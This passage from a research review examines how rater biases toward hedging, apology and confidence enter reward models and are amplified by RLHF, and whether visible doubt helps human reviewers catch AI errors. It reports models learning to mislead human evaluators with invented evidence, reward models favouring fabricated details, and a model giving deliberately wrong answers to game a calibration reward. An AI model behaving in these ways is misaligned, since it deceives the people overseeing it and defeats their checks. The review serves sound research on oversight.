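Six versions with 680 ratings each would require 4,080 ratings of harmful responses. The researchers would need a similar number for harmless responses to tell whether a cue makes raters more lenient or worse at distinguishing harmful responses from harmless ones. At one minute per rating, both sets would take about 136 hours, which an AI company could afford. Comparing five cues with the plain version also creates five chances of a false positive, so the researchers should use a stricter significance threshold and collect more ratings.

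The formula assumes independent ratings, but labels from the same person aren't independent. If each rater saw only one kind of cue and labelled 20 harmful responses, with a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same rater, the number needed per version would nearly double, from 680 to about 1,330. Giving every rater a mixture of versions avoids most of this problem, because a strict rater is then strict with all of them. The researchers would still need many different responses, or one unusual example could determine the result.

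Researchers would also have to select harmful responses deliberately. In Vidgen and colleagues' tests, the reference models gave unsafe responses only 1.2% of the time. At that rate, finding 680 harmful examples would require about 57,000 responses for each version. But raters who see harm in every second response may become more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

Responses that the experts disagree about are worth including in a separate analysis. Nobody could calculate a missed-harm rate for them, but if raters marked the plain versions unsafe more often than the apologetic ones, random assignment would still show that the apology changed their verdicts.

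## Does the bias reach reward models and trained models?

If many raters favour or penalise a cue such as hedging, a reward model can learn that bias from their choices. RLHF can then turn a slight preference into a consistent pattern in the trained model's outputs.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a rater compares two answers, A and B. Let Δq be how much better A is than B. Let Δc be 1 if only A contains a certain cue, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. We can model the rater's choice like this:

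P(rater chooses A) = σ(Δq + βΔc)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. β is the strength of the bias. It is positive if raters favour the cue, negative if they mark it down, and zero if they ignore it. Without the β term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models.

When two answers are equally good and only one has the cue, the formula reduces to σ(β). If raters pick the answer with the cue 55% of the time, β is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. A developer would need nearly 800 such comparisons for an 80% chance of telling 55% from 50%, so a bias of this size is easy to miss.

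The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers adjust the scores until σ of the first answer's score minus the second's matches how often raters chose the first. With enough data, the best fit is r = q + βc, where c is 1 if the answer has the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Developers can't tell from the choices alone which part of the score is quality and which part is bias.

RLHF then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities are from the old ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard solution to this problem, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r ÷ λ), where r is the answer's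 reward score.

Now suppose the cue is cost-free, meaning that answers with it are just as good on the whole as answers without it. The quality terms cancel, which leaves:

new odds of the cue = old odds × exp(β ÷ λ)

With β at 0.20 and λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds that a cue appears by about 7.4, which is the raters' 55-to-45 preference odds raised to the tenth power. A cue that appeared in 20% of the original model's answers (odds of 0.25) appears in about 65% of the trained model's answers (odds of 1.86).

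A bias against a cue works the same way in reverse. The table shows how often each cue appears after training if it appeared in 20% of answers before training.

| λ | Cue that raters prefer 55% of the time | Hedge that raters prefer 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.4% |

Training a model to hedge less removes hedges from wrong answers as well as correct ones. In Sadi and colleagues' data, 1,000 answers would include about 110 hedged errors and 62 hedged correct answers. If training divided the odds of a hedge by 7.4 and changed nothing else, about 19 hedged errors and 9 hedged correct answers would remain. Each remaining hedge would be at least as reliable a sign of error as before, but someone who rejected every hedged answer would catch about 19 errors instead of 110.

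Raters could prevent this by rewarding hedges on wrong answers enough to outweigh their dislike of hedging. But they would have to know which answers were wrong, and raters who rely on tone often don't know.

Apologies could spread in the same way if a developer used an LLM judge to provide the rewards. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, adding an apology and a false claim to refuse raised a model's win rate by 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. If the win rate rose from 50% to 65%, β would be about 0.62. With λ at 0.1, a sentence that opened 1% of the original model's answers would then open about 83% of the trained model's. A developer would probably notice such an odd opening long before it became that common, but might not notice a milder apology.

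### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that all raters have the same bias on every request, that the reward model learns it exactly, and that training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty. In practice, raters differ and training algorithms only approximate the optimum. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score is equivalent to halving λ. The 65% figure therefore shows how quickly a bias can grow, but it isn't a forecast for any particular model.

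The assumption that the cue is cost-free matters most for hedges, which can make an answer more honest or less useful. Shapira and colleagues give a more general result that doesn't need this assumption. If p is the share of the original model's answers that have some feature, then:

change in the share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r ÷ λ) among answers with the feature, m₀ is the average among answers without it, and Z is the average among all answers. In the worked example, the formula again gives a rise of 45 percentage points, from 20% to 65%.

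Because of the factor p(1 − p), training barely changes a habit that the original model almost always or almost never shows. The averages are of exponentials, so a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate them. A habit that lowers the average score could therefore still spread if it appears in some of the highest-scoring answers.

A developer can produce a similar effect without further training by generating several answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. If four answers are equally good and each has a 20% chance of containing the cue, at least one will contain it 59% of the time. Even a tiny bias toward the cue in the reward model would then give an answer containing it the highest score.

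Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this changed models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. They did not study hedging or apology. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also assumes that a reward model can absorb raters' bias and that training can amplify it, but examines a different source of bias.

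### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues, who ran the trivia game, also looked for a bias against hedging in four datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When only one of the two texts was hedged, the hedged text was chosen 9% less often.

This is close to the preference in the worked example. If the gap is nine percentage points, plain text won about 54.5% of the time and β for a hedge is about −0.18. If the gap is instead relative, so that hedged text won 0.91 times as often as plain text, β is about −0.09. With λ at 0.1, hedging would fall from 20% of answers to about 4% in the first case and 9% in the second.

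Plain text also beat text with expressions of certainty by 9%, and those expressions were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). As in the trivia game, raters seem to dislike hedging rather than like words such as "definitely".

These comparisons didn't control for quality. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of nine language models, 53% of answers with expressions of certainty were correct, compared with 32% of hedged answers. If the preference data followed a similar pattern, raters had good reason to reject more of the hedged answers. Some or all of the 9% gap would then reflect quality rather than bias. A reward model that can't check facts might still learn to mark down every hedge, including those on correct answers.

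Zhou and colleagues also used the OpenAssistant reward model to score openings such as "I think it's" as answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If we treat these as Bradley–Terry scores, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that a rater would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the one in the training data.

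But the reward model scored fragments that didn't name a capital. It was presumably trained on complete answers, so these scores may be weak evidence of how it treats a hedge in a full response. The order of the scores fits a bias against hedging, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

Models at different stages of training also fit the pattern. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and the one OpenAI trained on human-written instructions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF version did the reverse. Llama 2 changed in the same direction, but that comparison combined instruction training with RLHF, so it's unclear which caused the change.

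Hosking and colleagues add weaker evidence. They found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality, so a model could often raise its score by sounding more assertive, whatever the cause of the correlation. At similar levels of quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without the same kind of RLHF.

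The two models also differed in size, training data and developer, so RLHF may not explain the difference. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, and the comparison favoured Cohere's model.

One of their examples suggests that RLHF might also encourage caution. When asked for a sloe gin recipe with no instruction about tone, Command gave one, while Llama 2 warned that making it "may not be legal in all jurisdictions" and advised against trying without proper knowledge. A model could become more assertive about facts and more cautious about harm if raters reward both, as the first two views together would predict. One recipe isn't enough to establish that this happened, but it illustrates how an average assertiveness score could hide such a change.

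### Reward models can add biases of their own

A reward model's preference for confidence needn't come from its raters. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of an answer, then compared how reward models scored the same answer with a high number (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). The models consistently gave the answer a higher score with the high number, whether it was originally the better or the worse one of its pair.

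The researchers then attached the high confidence number to the worse answer and the low one to the better answer. The reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the numbers, so a statement of confidence could override part of what they had learned about quality.

Leng and colleagues note that reward-model training data generally contains few or no such confidence scores. If so, the reward models didn't learn to prefer a 9 to a 2 simply by copying raters' choices. They may have generalised from confident wording in ordinary answers, or from reviews and exam results in which higher numbers are better. The experiment also used numbers at the end of answers rather than hedged wording, so we can't infer from it how the same reward models would score "I'm not sure".

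Leng and colleagues report that models stated higher confidence after RLHF than before it. This didn't always worsen their calibration, because RLHF also changed their accuracy. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, standard RLHF reduced the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy on four of six datasets and increased it on the other two.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people more closely. They used Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored them.

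People slightly disliked these features on average (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model rewarded them (+0.36). Across all five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, rising to more than half for vagueness and jargon.

Vagueness is the closest of the five to hedging, but they differ. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" is vague but expresses no doubt, while "exercise possibly reduces visceral fat" is hedged but fairly specific. A reward model could reward the first and penalize the second. Both tendencies would leave raters with less information about where the trained model might be wrong.

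In the training data for these reward models, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, almost the same as the 55% in the worked example. In the controlled pairs, however, the reward models favoured jargon much more often than people did. This contradicts the formula's assumption that the reward model learns the raters' bias exactly, so a developer can't estimate the reward model's bias from the ratings alone.

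Invented detail can also raise a reward model's score. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and tested them on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. They used three other language models to rewrite answers with and without each feature. On questions about made-up events, adding specific false details raised the score by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1 in favor of the answer with the false details.

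Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for human judges, favoured the answers with false details only 15.6% of the time. A fabricated date or quotation can make an answer sound well informed without any confident wording, so removing a bias about words such as "possibly" and "definitely" would not fix this problem. The same search found that, in some conversations, the reward model scored answers higher when they had triple spaces between words, which probably no rater wanted.

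### Does RLHF make errors harder to catch?

The evidence so far doesn't show that people are worse at judging a model after RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it, and another wrote short programs. The researchers trained a copy of each model with RLHF and had people judge outputs from both the copy and the original.

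Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs as correct, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Missed errors before RLHF | Missed errors after RLHF |
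|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF made people approve more outputs but barely made the outputs more accurate. The raters seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained model's outputs. They used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

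Wen and colleagues didn't measure hedging or assertiveness, but they found from the raters' comments that the trained model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence and at keeping a false argument consistent. In one case, a rater agreed with a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The trained model's programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people wrote. These changes affect an answer's content, so they aren't distorting cues in the strict sense, but they could make the answer sound more authoritative.

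*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems with the original paper's training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the training code cut them to 482 tokens before giving them to the model. In most cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

The reward models also scored the answers without seeing the story, so they could judge whether an argument sounded convincing but not whether it was true. A model trained on those scores can't learn to answer more accurately and can only raise its score by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

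They then gave the full story to both models. They also switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it give its reasoning before its answer. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original setup.

The newer model and the new prompt account for some of the difference, though Chandna and colleagues didn't test them separately. In one test, they kept both but again shortened the stories for the language model and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Restoring the text therefore made a large difference, which supports their main criticism.

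They reran only one of the three setups, and without human raters. The best-known result, the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, came from the other reward model. That model had the same problem, because it never saw the story either, but they didn't retrain it. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they didn't repeat the training. Their corrected model made fewer errors, but nobody checked whether people would catch the remaining ones.

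In their reply, the original researchers say that popular training software commonly cuts text short and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They stand by their claim that the model learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the language model. Many raters don't have time to check an answer against its sources, but developers normally let a model read the document it has to answer questions about. The original paper also didn't mention either restriction, so readers couldn't take them into account.

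The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make errors more convincing when neither the model nor the reward depends on the truth, but weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF does this. The lesson for hedging is that if raters can't check facts and reward answers for sounding right, training can make answers sound better without making them more accurate.

### Fixes inside the reward model

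If a developer knows β, the simplest fix is to subtract it from the score of every answer with the cue. The odds of the cue then stay where they were before training. Shapira and colleagues derive such a penalty for sycophancy and show that it prevents sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. For hedges that raters mark down, the correction would be a bonus. Either way, the model would keep its original rate of hedging, which is useful only if the original hedges were in the right places.

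Another approach is to retrain the reward model on pairs that separate the cue from quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner. The reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

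The extra training reduced disagreement over vagueness by 22.8 points, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, and over list formatting from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models hadn't favoured those two features more than people did before the extra training, so it made them too strict. Similar training on apologies could teach a reward model to mark down every apology, including suitable ones.

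A reward model that ignored hedges would need training pairs in which adding a hedge never changed the winner. A reward model that rewarded accurate hedges would need to prefer doubt on wrong answers and confidence on right ones. Leng and colleagues tried something close to the second. They made two versions of each answer in a pair, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score, then trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on the winning answer and low confidence on the losing one.

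Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during RLHF. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the answer, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores. The final reward is:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores one point below average, the same confidence subtracts 0.8, while a confidence of 0.1 adds 0.8.

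The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on a set of common-sense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. For AUC, higher is better.

| Training | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| Standard RLHF | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
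| Adjusted scores | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

Both fixes brought the model's confidence closer to its average accuracy, but neither made that confidence much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On a set of science questions, the AUC fell from 0.651 with standard RLHF to 0.612 and 0.589 with the fixes. The fixes would therefore mainly help raters who get no feedback, because raters who do get it, like Li and Steyvers' participants, can learn to correct for overconfident scores.

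Neither method uses the correct answers. Leng and colleagues present this as an advantage because it makes the methods cheap, but as a result both treat the winning or higher-scoring answer as the one that deserves confidence. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded authoritative, either method would teach the model to be confident about that answer.

### When a computer can check the answer

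For maths problems, programs and some factual questions, developers can replace the rater's verdict with an automatic check. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, tone doesn't affect it. In the formula, β is zero and exp(β ÷ λ) is 1, so training doesn't directly encourage or discourage a hedge that leaves the answer's correctness unchanged.

But this reward also gives the model no reason to express doubt. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know", and a confident guess earns as much as a hedged one. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with several that also depended on stated confidence. Models trained on correctness alone were generally the most overconfident.

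One alternative, which Tan and colleagues take from earlier work, rewards a correct answer with 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one with −c², where c is the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.20 if it states a confidence of 1, 0.27 if it states 0.9, and 0.36 if it states 0.6. The average is highest when the stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. It also rises with that chance, so the reward still encourages accuracy.

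This balance is easy to upset. If the developer doubles the weight on calibration, a model that tries to answer a question with a 30% chance of success can earn an average reward of at most −0.12. It can get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, learned to do much the same. The table shows its accuracy on questions about short documents, some of which the researchers had removed.

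| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and calibration | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double weight on calibration | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Calibration only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With double weight on calibration, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, where the model had the least to gain from attempting an answer. Some of its answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. That may be appropriate when a key document is missing, but the model also answered this way on questions it could have answered correctly. With equal weights, accuracy was almost the same as with correctness alone.

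These experiments used numbers, not hedges in ordinary sentences. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tries to connect the two through a step in which a language model edits an answer so that the wording of each sentence conveys a given level of confidence but still sounds natural. Readers may still not interpret the wording as intended.

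Checking individual claims can also encourage too much hedging. If a model captions a photograph with "possibly a dog, perhaps near a lake", a judge may hesitate to mark either claim wrong. To discourage such hedging, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, sets a hedge allowance based on the caption's length and cuts the reward for each extra hedge. One extra hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. The rule counts phrases such as "maybe" and "appears", so it penalises excess hedges equally whether they are accurate or evasive.

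Safety ratings are harder to replace with automatic checks. A computer could check the claim that bleach and vinegar release chlorine against a reference answer and reward the model for matching it. But no answer key can cover every decision about when a warning is needed or when instructions are too dangerous to give. Developers still depend on raters or LLM judges for those decisions, so a bias towards apology or against hedging can enter the reward.

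## Does visible doubt help people who check AI work?

People who review AI outputs before use have to find errors in individual outputs, usually with limited time. Visible doubt could lead them to read an output more critically or help them decide which outputs to read first. Besides hedges, they may see doubt in how long an AI takes to respond and in the reasoning it displays.

### How people interpret a pause

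People often assume that someone who answers slowly is unsure. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested whether people judge AI the same way. Across seven experiments, 506 people watched a person or an AI make choices, such as which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. In six of the experiments, participants rated how confident the agent seemed in each choice, from 0 to 100. The researchers called the AI a "robot" or a "computer algorithm", and when they compared it with a person, they gave both the same pattern of accuracy and speed.

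In all three experiments that tested response times, faster choices looked more confident. In the first, speed affected ratings of the robot about a quarter more than ratings of the person. In a quiz about countries' populations, speed again affected how confident the agent seemed, but whether its choice was right made no significant difference overall. Observers who don't know the answer may therefore rely on timing.

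People also saw more confidence in the AI than in a person who behaved the same way:

| Task | Perceived confidence of the person | Perceived confidence of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, human-like behaviour | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| Finding the pattern, machine-like behaviour | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Finding the pattern, AI called an "algorithm" | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Comparing countries' populations | 59.1 | 63.2 |
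| Naming the emotion on a face | 70.3 | 69.9 |

The gap disappeared when the task was judging emotions, perhaps because people don't expect a machine to read faces well. The last experiment supports this explanation. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. Both then got about 65% right, but participants still rated the first as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). A reviewer who expects an AI to be accurate may therefore see confidence in an output that gives no sign of it.

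These participants judged how sure an agent seemed, not whether to accept its work. In the one experiment on advice, they changed their choice more often after advice from an algorithm than after equally good advice from a person, but Colombatto and Fleming didn't test whether the speed of the advice mattered.

A chatbot takes time to write a long answer, so users may interpret a delay as effort instead of doubt. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's "thinking" display commonly took the time as a sign of effort, and when the chatbot gave expert-style advice, they said they trusted it more. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), trust stayed high even when the answer took 20 seconds, although one participant wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

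The largest test comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer almost instantly instead of generating a new one on screen. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually, but 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also seven percentage points more likely to call them incorrect when they appeared at once.

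The instant version did not do better, as it should have if visitors had treated speed as a sign of confidence and rewarded it. Slower answers gained no detectable advantage either. When heavy load on the site's server and the model providers delayed answers that appeared gradually, the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the wait. Visitors seem to have responded to seeing the text unfold, not to hesitation. A pause is also a poor guide for reviewers because a busy server can delay an answer that the model had no difficulty producing.

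### How well "wait" marks an error

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often with phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the use of "wait" corresponds to actual mistakes. They gave a model pairs of partly solved maths problems that were identical except for an arithmetic error planted in one version. The model continued both versions, and the researchers checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

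In the final version of one open model, OLMo-3 RL-Zero, the word appeared after 73.7% of the passages with an error and 25.4% of those without. Before the model's reinforcement learning, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. Training made the word a better sign of error but also produced more false alarms.

How much a reader should infer from "wait" depends on how common errors are. If half of all passages contained an error, about 74% of the passages followed by "wait" would be wrong. If only one in ten did, the figure would be about 24%, because there would be more correct passages to trigger false alarms.

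The absence of the word "wait" is even harder to interpret. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that solved 91.4% of the test problems, wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens, then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and it stopped writing the word. A reviewer who counted the word to measure doubt could also get different results from the same model at different settings, since OLMo-3 RL-Zero wrote it about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at one level of randomness and 76.5 times at a lower one.

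A further problem for people who review final answers is that "wait" may mark an error the model goes on to fix. The visibly hesitant bleach advice gives the wrong gas and then the right one, so its conclusion is correct. *Oops, Wait* (2026) also distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the model has effectively reached its answer from one that comes after. The second kind usually introduces a double-check or a summary. Readers can't easily tell the two apart without following the reasoning.

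There is little evidence on how people react to these phrases. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display a model's reasoning, some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations. Most of the others said they trusted the answer more because they understood how the model had reached it. Participants judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with every display, so the questions were too easy to show whether hesitations helped them find mistakes.

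### Tone and errors in displayed reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* provides better evidence on tone. Its 800 participants each read one AI judgment about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, along with the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone with words such as "might" and "definitely". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the judgment and trusted the system.

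| Tone of the reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Original wording | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported significantly fewer errors when the tone was confident. The difference between hedged reasoning and the original wording could easily be due to chance, so the experiment supports avoiding a confident tone more strongly than it supports adding hedges. In the trivia game, hedges had a large effect and confident phrases a small one. Participants in this experiment had a whole argument to examine, rather than the few words Marvin's players had.

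The figures also don't establish whether tone affected people's ability to find errors, because they appear to include the intact reasoning as well as the damaged reasoning. On average, people reported errors in about 58% of the damaged examples and 15.5% of the intact ones, and the three percentages in the table are too low to come from damaged examples alone. A confident tone may have made people less willing to report an error in any example, which would reduce false alarms as well as correct reports.

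Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, so a manager who asked reviewers how much they trusted the system wouldn't learn that its confident wording had made them less critical. Trust did depend on whether people noticed an error. Those who missed one rated their trust at 3.12, almost the same as people who read intact reasoning (3.23), while those who reported one rated it at 1.99.

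Missing steps were the hardest errors to find. People noticed 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. Missing steps were also the most common error when the researchers examined reasoning from six models. People may have overlooked them partly because some readers considered the missing step too obvious to mention. Hedging can only cast doubt on what is stated, so more careful wording wouldn't necessarily expose a missing step.

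Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared kinds of explanation instead of tones. High-school graduates judged AI answers to problems few of them could solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

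| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers but no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that displayed reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so chance could produce a 14-point difference between two groups. The true uncertainty is larger because each person made several judgments.

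The people who saw the arguments for and against, which were the closest thing to expressed doubt, accepted the fewest wrong answers. A specific reason why an answer may be wrong gives a reviewer something to check, which "I'm not sure" doesn't. The result is promising, but the groups were too small to confirm it.

When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were right. When they didn't, they accepted only 36%, but 67% of their judgments were right. Hesitant or confused passages may have led them to reject wrong answers, but Palod and colleagues didn't record which features of the reasoning had that effect.

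Neither experiment tested the effect of "wait" on its own. *Critical or Compliant?* varied ordinary hedges and expressions of certainty, while Palod and colleagues compared whole explanations that differed in length, detail and purpose. A direct test would show people the same reasoning with and without a sentence such as "Wait, let me check that", using both correct and incorrect reasoning. It would also need to separate cases where "wait" leads to a correction from cases where it doesn't.

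### Automation bias

A sign of doubt helps only if the reviewer acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that reliance on AI can encourage automation bias.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied work much like that of paid raters. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers chose the figures themselves, so they controlled where the errors were.

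Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. They missed more errors than the others, presumably because accepting a figure took less work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% for the others). Such leniency could still be a problem in safety reviews, since accepting a dangerous output usually does more harm than rejecting a harmless one.

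A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. People who first saw three wrong figures were about as good at finding later errors as people who first saw three correct ones, perhaps because nobody pointed out the early errors.

Attitudes to AI were a better predictor of missed errors. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. People weren't randomly assigned their attitudes, so something else about them may explain the difference. But the result fits Colombatto and Fleming's finding that people see more confidence in an AI they believe to be accurate. Reviewers who view AI favourably may need a stronger sign of doubt before they recheck its work.

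Some missed errors had causes other than automation bias. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the accounting rules to recognise. Many probably didn't understand the rules well enough. Since everyone saw the AI's suggestions, the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have missed without them.

Automation bias may also be weaker in professional work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why only some studies find it. Much of the strong evidence came from crowdworkers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work in their own field found weaker evidence or none.

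That pattern has several possible causes. Experts know more, care more about the result and may have more time. Ziadeh and Knoche also compared separate studies that differed in other ways. Their review therefore suggests caution in applying crowdworkers' results to doctors, but it doesn't prove that expertise protects people. Safety raters are often more like the crowdworkers than the doctors, because they may judge hundreds of outputs on unfamiliar subjects and rarely face the consequences of a mistake.

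### Hedges as an alarm

Even if hedges don't make people read more critically, they could still help reviewers decide what to read. Suppose a reviewer can recognise any error but doesn't have time to read every answer. In the data from Sadi and colleagues, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Out of every 1,000 answers, 444 were wrong and 172 were hedged. A reviewer who read only the hedged answers would find about 110 of the errors and miss the other 334. The table shows what happens if the reviewer starts with the hedged answers and then picks from the others at random.

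| Answers read | Errors found, hedged answers first | Errors found, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 172 | 110 | 76 |
| 300 | 162 | 133 |
| 500 | 242 | 222 |
| 1,000 | 444 | 444 |

Hedges are most useful when the reviewer can read only a small share of the answers. The advantage peaks at 34 errors, when the reviewer has read all the hedged answers, and then shrinks.

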